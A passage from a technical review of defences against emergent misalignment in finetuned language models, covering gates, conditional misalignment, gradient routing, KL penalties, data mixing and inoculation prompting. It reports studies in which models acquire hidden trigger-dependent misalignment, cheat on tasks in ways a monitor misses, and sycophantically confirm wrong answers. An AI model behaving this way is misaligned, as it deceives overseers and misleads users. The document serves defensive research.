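In a test on ordinary prompts, about six of 800 answers would show the trait, which looks like near-complete containment. If one prompt in ten in actual use resembles the training format, the trait appears in 3.1% of all answers, and about three quarters of those answers come from the prompts that resemble the training format. This calculation assumes that the gate is always fully open or fully closed, and that the prompts that open it are not otherwise more likely to bring out the trait.

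### Misalignment that appears only in familiar contexts

Finetuning can produce a similar pattern without an explicit gate. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three interventions that reduce emergent misalignment on standard questions: mixing benign examples into the harmful data, finetuning on benign examples afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. They did not test a gate, so their results apply to gates only by analogy.

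The main mixing experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 finetuned on insecure code mixed with helpful chat answers, with three seeds for each proportion. The models answered the eight questions from Betley and colleagues both plain and with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task.

| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
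|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The chat examples played much the same role as a gate's reference prompts. Training on them made the models behave well in ordinary conversation but left the misalignment in place for prompts that looked like code. That misalignment was still broad, because it appeared in answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

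The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues wrote recipes in which only the fish and seafood dishes contained poison. After training on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

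Further finetuning on benign data did better. After 10,000 chat examples, a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 0.41% with the Python instruction, still about ten times the rate without it.

The rewording experiments cast doubt on the educational control, in which the user requests insecure code for a course. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When Dubiński and colleagues surrounded the same questions with a note about preparing class materials, the rate of misaligned answers averaged 7.1% over seven seeds. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

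Inoculation prompting produced cues that a developer would struggle to guess. One dataset mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 models trained on it and tested in that format gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten more models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten gave the name in at most 1% of answers. With it, the nine models in which inoculation had worked gave the name almost every time. Those nine also gave it at substantial rates, which varied widely between seeds, when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

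These hidden triggers were weaker under some training conditions. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers written by another model, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the rate was 11.6%, and similar and opposite prompts no longer triggered any misalignment.

An explicit gate trained on the same code and chat examples would have the same information about where the update belongs, so it could also learn to open on anything formatted as code. However, a developer can read g(x) for a prompt without sampling answers or scoring them with a judge model, so it takes little compute to search a large collection of prompts for any that open the gate. The collection still has to include the right prompts, and a handwritten list would probably leave out an instruction that means the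 opposite of the training prompt.

### Experiments with learned gates

Researchers have built learned gates for related purposes, but none of the three designs described here was a test of whether a gate can confine a harmful trait to one domain after deployment. They therefore provide no direct evidence that such a gate would succeed or fail.

*CLEAR* (2026) uses a gate for the opposite purpose, to switch on an update that makes the model safer. The adapter is trained only on unsafe prompts paired with safe answers, and the gate suppresses it on low-risk prompts. The model first reads the prompt with the adapter off and calculates a single gate value, which then scales the adapter in every layer. Calculating the value first avoids a problem with separate gates in each layer, where an open gate in an early layer changes the activations that later gates take as input. But the single value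 applies to the whole prompt, so if a user asked about medicine and money together, a gate meant for medical advice would also apply the update to the financial part of the answer.

*When to Adapt* (2026) tested a gated module called the Engram Adapter. After training on news articles, the model scored 53.57% on medical exam questions, compared with 53.65% for the original model and up to 54.90% for ordinary LoRA. The adapter was still active on some tokens in the medical questions, but the gate kept its contribution small. Exam accuracy is a coarse measure and is weak evidence of whether a trait would have spread. The paper also doesn't include LoRA with only a gate added as a formal baseline, so the gate may not be the only reason the score barely changed.

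The slight improvement with ordinary LoRA shows that some generalisation is useful. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, argue that methods that block all generalisation look better than they should when only a harmful trait could spread. They therefore used data with both a desired and an undesired trait. In one case, the training answers gave reckless sports advice in French, and a good method would let the French spread but not the misalignment.

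Their method works like preventative steering, except that a LoRA adapter, rather than a vector, supplies the undesired trait. They train this inoculation adapter on the undesired trait alone, then freeze it and leave it attached while a second adapter learns from the mixed data. Only the second adapter remains at deployment.

They also tried two versions with gates. In one, the frozen adapter contributes

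B(g(x) ⊙ Ax)

where g(x) now has a separate value for each of the adapter's ranks, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The gates start half open and learn at 30 times the rate of the second adapter. The complementary version also multiplies the second adapter's ranks by 1 − g(x), so that one adapter contributes less where the other contributes more.

Averaged over nine combinations of model and data, the ungated method suppressed the undesired trait most strongly, while both gated versions kept more of the desired trait, though the confidence intervals were wide. In three of the nine combinations, Riché and colleagues also looked for hidden triggers by testing harmless system prompts that shared words or structure with an inoculation prompt, or negated it. The ungated method added none. The version with gates on only the frozen adapter added a few weak triggers in one combination,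 and the complementary version added clearly visible ones in two. All these triggers were weaker than those left by inoculation prompting.

The gates may have caused these triggers by weakening the frozen adapter in some contexts. The second adapter would then have had to produce the undesired trait itself to fit the data, and could have learned to do so only in those contexts. Removing the gates at deployment would not undo that learning.

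### Gradient routing

An earlier approach controls which parts of the network each example can train, rather than which inputs the update acts on. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) leave the forward pass unchanged but multiply the gradient in the backward pass by a mask that the developer chooses for each example, typically 1 for parts that may learn from it and 0 for the rest. After training, they delete the part that received the unwanted learning, and the finished model has no gate that could open by mistake.

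They first tested this on a small model trained on children's stories. They sent what it learned from stories about forests and trees to extra neurons, which they later deleted. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, deleting these neurons reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. The method also made the model perform worse on other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed.

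In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons at first damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text as badly as those of hazardous biology text. After brief retraining on web text and two of the biology examples, the loss was still 0.182 above its original value on the biology text but only 0.032 above it on web text. When they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, the increase on biology text was still 0.171, so the deletion had also impaired predictions of other words.

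Cloud and colleagues call this wider effect absorption. Once the chosen neurons hold features useful for the routed examples, they also help predict similar unlabelled examples. That leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. They attach two adapters to a frozen model. A monitor flags some of the hacks, and gradient masks make flagged examples train only a disposable adapter, while other examples train both. The developer removes the disposable adapter at the end. The optimizer Adam rescales gradients, which would partly cancel the masks' effect on gradient size, so they calculate Adam's running average of squared gradients as if there were no masks.

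In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat in three ways, but the monitor detected only one. Penalising the detected method taught the model to cheat another way in about 26% of attempts. With routing, removing the disposable adapter cut cheating to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When both adapters learned from every example, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the disposable adapter was removed.

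In a second experiment, Ward and colleagues tested routing in a context that should bring out the behaviour. They finetuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding tasks, half of which contained hacks, labelled a fifth of the hacks, and then explicitly told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The model trained with routing never cheated, while the original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated on about 30% of the tasks. A model trained without routing cheated on about 80%. They trained only one seed per method, and refusing to cheat when told to is partly a failure to follow instructions.

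Routing can fail if what the disposable adapter learns from flagged hacks does not generalise to the hacks that the monitor misses. The adapter can also absorb skills needed for the intended task, which the model loses when the adapter is deleted. Deletion also removes the trait from the narrow domain, where containment is meant to preserve it. To keep the trait there, a developer would have to switch the adapter on for prompts from that domain, which again requires a gate.

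## Constraints on the model's outputs and how they differ

An output-level constraint penalises changes in the model's answers to chosen reference prompts, whereas weight, activation and gate constraints act on the model's internals.

### The Kullback–Leibler penalty

Let p₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives to answer y, and p(y) the finetuned model's probability for the same answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

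KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero only when the two models agree on every answer. The training loss becomes

loss = task loss + λ × (average KL divergence on the reference prompts)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the training program compares the probabilities token by token.

Suppose that a reference prompt about savings has only two possible answers, one cautious and one reckless, and that the original model gives them probabilities of 95% and 5%. Finetuning on bad medical advice could end in a broad solution, which changes these probabilities to 60% and 40%, or a narrow one, which leaves them alone. The divergence of the broad solution is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) = 0.556. If the broad solution also fits the medical data slightly better, the totals are:

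| Solution | Task loss | Divergence | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Broad | 0.10 | 0.556 | 0.100 | 0.128 | 0.211 |
| Narrow | 0.15 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

The narrow solution has the lower total loss once λ exceeds about 0.09. However, the penalty for small changes is still low, so the trait can leak slightly. For example, raising the probability of the reckless answer from 5% to 6% adds a divergence of only 0.001.

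A geometric constraint blocks one route by which finetuning could change these probabilities, but the loss doesn't penalise the others. The KL term rises whenever the probabilities change, even if the update has rerouted the trait through a frozen layer or a substitute direction. Its gradient also reaches whichever trainable weights caused the change, so the developer doesn't have to identify them.

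The penalty also avoids a weakness of projections that use a gradient from the start of training, which have nothing to remove when a score starts at its minimum. Because training recalculates the penalty at every step, it starts to oppose a change as soon as the probabilities move.

### What a weight penalty leaves out

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compare output and weight penalties directly in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught a small Qwen2.5 model 8,000 new facts, mixed with 8,000 it already knew, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Ordinary finetuning reduced accuracy on these other facts by about 15 percentage points from its peak. With a KL penalty, the drop was about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many of the new facts.

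The KL penalty preserved the old facts better than any of the weight-space methods tested. These were an L2 penalty on movement away from earlier weights, a version that scales the penalty on each parameter by its estimated importance, LoRA at several ranks, and weight decay. Final accuracy on the old facts was between 0.78 and 0.84 with these methods and 0.91 with the KL penalty. In a related test on 10,000 invented facts, strengthening the L2 penalty reduced forgetting only by hindering the new learning.

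Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of memory. A matrix W stores each fact by linking a key k, which represents the subject, to an output direction u, which represents the answer. Learning a new fact adds

ΔW = η(u_new − ū)k_newᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. For an old fact with key k_old, the score of an answer y then changes by

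η u_y·(u_new − ū) × (k_new·k_old)

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If the rest of the product is 2, an overlap of 0.7 changes the old score by 1.4, while an overlap of 0.1 changes it by 0.2. The size of ΔW is the same in both cases because it does not depend on k_old. A penalty on size is therefore the same for an update that disturbs old answers as for one that barely changes them, whereas a KL penalty depends on the scores.

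To test the role of overlap, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of 10,000 invented places. The model forgot 10.3 percentage points of its old knowledge when the names were assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and 2.1 points when they were random identifiers. Two kinds of partly scrambled name fell in between, in the order that their similarity to real city names predicted. With a million invented places, the loss was 39 points for the realistic names and at most 4 for the identifiers. The average similarities varied much less than the forgetting, from 0.45 to 0.71. Kaplan and colleagues therefore claim that their model predicts the order of the effects but not their size.

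The argument applies to traits only by analogy, since losing a fact is different from acquiring a habit of giving reckless advice. The penalty also used the finetuning examples rather than separate reference prompts, but half of those examples were facts the model already knew, and these may have served the same purpose as reference prompts.

### Why the narrow solution is unstable

The savings example assumed that the broad solution fits the data better. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) examined this idea. According to the summary in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026), becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in one domain, and the general solution is more stable. A KL penalty suppressed the general misalignment, but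 the misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty.

The savings example shows why this might happen. The penalty raised the broad solution's loss above the narrow one's. Setting λ back to zero removes the penalty, so the broad solution again has the lower loss. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, by contrast, misalignment returned while the penalty on internal features was still being applied.

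How much this fragility matters depends on who controls later training. A company that sells finetuning as a service can apply the penalty to every run, but one that releases the weights cannot stop others from training the model further without it.

### A comparison of defences on harmful data

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences on the same models and data. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, using 5,400 examples of each. They measured the out-of-domain rate with Betley and colleagues' eight questions, each in three formats, and the in-domain rate with 30 unseen questions from each dataset.

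The KL penalty in this study applied to the finetuning data, so it opposed the narrow behaviour as well as its spread. A second penalty, on feature distance, grew with the squared distance between the residual streams of the finetuned and original models at every fifth layer. The other defences were preventative steering with an "evil" vector, inoculation prompting, and data mixing, which adds ordinary helpful answers to the harmful examples. Averaged over the four datasets, the rates were:

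| Defence | Out-of-domain misalignment | In-domain misalignment | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Data mixing, 5% random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
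| Data mixing, 5% selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Data mixing came closest to containment, because the models kept the narrow behaviour at full strength but lost nearly all the general misalignment. Each figure for a single dataset comes from one training run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect at any of the five strengths tested. It also didn't reduce in-domain learning, which suggests that even the strongest setting was too weak to restrict the model. A stronger penalty of this kind might still work.

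For the KL penalty, the choice of strength mattered a great deal. On bad medical advice, the rates were:

| λ | Out-of-domain misalignment | In-domain misalignment |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

At the two highest strengths, the penalty mostly prevented the model from learning the task. At 0.03, it roughly halved the spread without reducing the narrow behaviour. At 0.1, the in-domain rate fell from 51.7% to 35.8%. If the two rates lay on the kind of line that Mukherjee and colleagues found, with a slope of 1 on the probit scale, the out-of-domain rate would have fallen from 19.8% to about 10%. It fell to 1.6%, so the penalty seems to have changed the relation between the two rates as well as reducing learning. Changing the rank did not change this relation.

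The best penalty strength also varied with the data. For insecure code, a λ of 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and lowered the in-domain rate only from 51.6% to 50.2%. For bad legal advice, the same setting only cut general misalignment from 25.3% to 18.4%. A provider who applies one setting to every customer's data would protect some models much better than others.

### How data mixing resembles a KL penalty

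Data mixing is also an output-level constraint, because it trains the model to give particular answers on prompts outside the narrow task. Its relation to the KL penalty is closest when the original model writes those answers. The average training loss on answers sampled from p₀ is

−Σ p₀(y) ln p(y) = KL(p₀‖p) + (a constant)

so training on such samples has the same effect, on average, as penalising the divergence. This version of the divergence has its two arguments reversed, but it too is zero only when the models agree. Answers from another source pull the model towards that source's style as well as towards good behaviour.

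The source of the mixed-in answers affected coherence in Qwen2.5-32B. With 5% of the mixed-in examples chosen at random from an existing dataset, an average of 7.4% of the model's answers to general questions were incoherent across the four harmful datasets. The figure fell to 1.8% when the original model had written the mixed-in answers to the same kinds of prompt.

Kaczér and colleagues improved on random mixing by selecting examples that a misaligned model finds unlikely. They first trained several misaligned models on domains other than the one under test. For each candidate example, they compared the average loss of those models, L_mis, with the loss of the aligned model, L_al:

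score = (L_mis − L_al)/(L_al + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents extreme scores. An example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the finetuned models less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out. The selected examples worked even for insecure code, although the misaligned models used for the selection had learned only from bad advice.

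The larger model needed more of this data. Adding selected examples equal to 5% of the finetuning data reduced its average out-of-domain rate from 30.3% to 4.5%, and adding 50% reduced it to 0.3%. At 50%, the in-domain rate was 41.3%, compared with 44.4% without any defence. Adding 50% more data also means roughly 50% more training, which is a substantial cost for a provider with many customers.

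### Effects on harmless learning

A defence that providers apply by default also affects customers whose data is harmless. Kaczér and colleagues tested this effect by finetuning a model on three versions of arithmetic in which symbols had new meanings, such as + for multiplication and × for addition. Ordinary finetuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38%, but with the KL penalty accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. The other defences had little effect on this task.

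The KL penalty did not reduce accuracy in a second test, which asked questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model answered none correctly before finetuning, 41.6% after ordinary finetuning and 44.6% after finetuning with the penalty. Learning an unfamiliar language may conflict less with the original model's predictions than learning that + means multiply. Both tests applied the penalty to the new task's own data. A penalty on separate reference prompts would not directly oppose learning the new arithmetic, but it could do so indirectly if those prompts included ordinary sums.

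In a third test, a 3B model learned to solve school mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, in which it trains on its own scored answers. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a defence, to 87.7% with a weak KL penalty, and to 93.7% when 20% of ordinary examples were mixed in. The strongest KL penalty reduced accuracy to 61.3%, below its starting level. Preventative steering had blocked nearly all the general misalignment in the earlier tests, but it made this harmless training fail, reducing accuracy to 38.3% at the setting used in the main comparison.

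### Trade-off curves with limited alignment data

Kaczér and colleagues found data mixing better than a KL penalty, but a different comparison reached the opposite conclusion. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, gave each method a small set of well-behaved examples, less than a quarter the size of the finetuning data, which did not cover all the contexts where misbehaviour might appear. They tested seven methods:

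| Method | How it uses the alignment data or aligned weights |
|---|---|
| Data mixing | Trains on the alignment data, sometimes with extra weight |
| KL penalty | Penalises changed answer probabilities on the alignment data |
| Representation constraint | Penalises changed activations on the alignment data at every layer |
| Gradient projection | Makes each task gradient orthogonal to the gradients on the alignment data |
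| Safe LoRA | Projects the LoRA update onto a subspace taken from the difference between aligned and base weights |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Trains the model to prefer aligned answers to misaligned ones |
| O-LoRA | Learns the task and the alignment data in orthogonal low-rank subspaces |

Most of these methods have an adjustable strength. Azarbal and colleagues varied it and plotted each model's task performance against its alignment on other prompts, which gives a curve for each method. A curve closer to the top right corner is better because it means more alignment for the same task performance. Comparing curves is fairer than comparing single points, because a method can look good at one setting just by preventing the model from learning.

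In the first experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as the alignment data. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between general alignment and performance on the narrow task, though neither eliminated the trade-off. Mixing in the 300 examples did not improve general alignment, and if anything reduced it slightly. Giving them more weight helped but made the model worse at the narrow task. Safe LoRA did worse than the other plotted methods, and O-LoRA did so poorly that the researchers left it off the plot.

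In the second experiment, a Gemma model with about two billion parameters learned to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked the model to confirm it. The model became better at mathematics but also more sycophantic. It began to confirm wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly when asked directly, including some about capital cities and medicine. The alignment data consisted of corrections to wrong claims about capital cities.

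Gradient projection was best placed on this plot, ahead of the KL penalty and the representation constraint, which also looked promising. This is the most favourable result for a geometric constraint in either experiment. But the error bars were wide even with six training seeds, and the method appears as a single point because it has no obvious strength setting to vary. It removes gradients computed from examples of good behaviour, whereas Nadaf's unsuccessful projection removed a fixed subspace of the residual stream. Azarbal and colleagues projected the gradients before passing them to the optimiser, which does not keep the final step orthogonal if the optimiser is Adam.

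The two studies probably disagree about mixing because their data differed. Kaczér and colleagues also added only about 270 examples in their 5% setting, but drew them from a collection covering many subjects. When Azarbal and colleagues replaced their examples with a more diverse safety dataset, mixing worked better. Kaczér and colleagues also applied their KL penalty to the harmful data, where it directly opposes the narrow task, while Azarbal and colleagues applied theirs to the alignment data, where it opposes only the spread of misalignment. They also mention that another group, working with the same medical data, independently found a KL penalty better than mixing at producing narrowly misaligned models.

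### Overfitting to the reference prompts

An output constraint covers only the prompts in the reference set, and a model can learn to behave well on those prompts while misbehaving on others. In the sycophancy experiment, alignment data on distant subjects did not prevent sycophancy about greatest common divisors, and only examples on that topic did.

Azarbal and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simpler setting. They taught a small Gemma model to name a colour when given a point and a trigger word, with triggers from seven categories such as foods, animals and positive emotions. They then reversed the colours for positive emotions only. The model learned the new rule but also applied it to the other categories, and its accuracy on all of them fell to zero.

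Adding examples with one trigger from another category usually corrected the model's answers for that trigger but for few others, even in the same category. Adding examples with five triggers from one category corrected more answers in that category and sometimes in others. Recovery depended on how close the added category was in meaning to the one that had changed. Random strings, the most distant category, recovered after a single trigger was added, while negative emotions recovered slowly and adding them rarely corrected answers in other categories.

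This suggests that a developer should choose many reference prompts from subjects close to the finetuning domain, where the trait is hardest to stop. A penalty on those prompts is also the most likely to interfere with the task. The developer of a medical model, for example, has to decide whether questions about nutrition or veterinary care fall inside the intended domain.

Testing whether the trait has spread requires fresh prompts, because the model has trained on the ones used in the penalty. Even fresh prompts test only the kind of prompt that the developer samples. If none of 300 independent fresh prompts brings out the trait, the true rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and the rate on other kinds remains unknown. Dubiński and colleagues found, for example, that mixing in ordinary chat left misalignment that appeared only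 when questions looked like code. Kaczér and colleagues asked their questions in three formats, but an average over formats can hide misalignment concentrated in one of them.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" to the training prompts, without changing the loss or constraining the model's internal geometry. The harmful answers in the data then follow from the instruction, so finetuning puts less pressure on the model to become harmful without it.

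When Drake and Eberstadt applied the method to insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B, general misalignment fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and the share of coherent code rose from 65% to 87%. They argue that the instruction removes the advantage of adopting a misaligned persona.

Results for bad advice were more mixed. In Kaczér and colleagues' 32B model, inoculation cut general misalignment after finetuning on bad legal advice from 40.8% to 4.5%, but it also cut the in-domain rate from 31.3% to 14.9%. In the 7B model, general misalignment fell from 25.3% to 16.5% and the in-domain rate from 22.7% to 18.1%. The larger model may have learned to link the bad answers more closely to the instruction, which would explain why it also gave fewer of them in the trained domain once the instruction was removed.

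### Combining output and geometric constraints

An output constraint such as a KL penalty discourages changes in the model's outputs whatever internal mechanism causes them, but only on the sampled prompts. A geometric constraint such as a projection blocks only one mechanism, though it does so on every prompt. A developer can use both, since the penalty changes the loss and the projection restricts which updates the model can make.

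Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, proposed such a combination for reinforcement learning. Their objective is to maximise the reward minus a KL penalty, subject to two conditions on the update to each weight matrix:

ΦᵀΔW = 0 and ΔWΨ = 0

Here Φ holds the eight output directions, and Ψ the eight input directions, along which the original matrix stretches vectors the most. The update adds nothing to the output along the directions in Φ and has no effect on inputs along the directions in Ψ. The method enforces this by placing a fixed projection on each side of an ordinary LoRA update, so both conditions hold whatever values Adam gives the LoRA matrices. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, the space of permitted updates still has 99.7% of the original dimensions.

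The guarantee applies to each layer separately, and Yang and colleagues note that it does not ensure that the whole model keeps its abilities.

They tested whether models kept other skills after training on mathematics. In GLM4-9B, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered accuracy on a tool-use test by 15.0 percentage points, while their method raised it by 0.9 points. But LoRA without the projections raised it by 0.7 points, so most of the protection may have come from the low-rank update. The tool-use test had only 68 examples.

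In a separate comparison of constraints, the same model scored 74.6% on mathematics with the projections, 72.3% with LoRA alone and 67.8% with KL regularisation. The comparison tested the projections and KL regularisation only separately, so it does not show what either adds to the other. It also measured ability, not the spread of a trait. Testing whether the combination contains a trait would require running the same finetuning on bad advice four times, with the projection, the KL penalty, both and neither, and comparing out-of-domain rates at equal in-domain rates.
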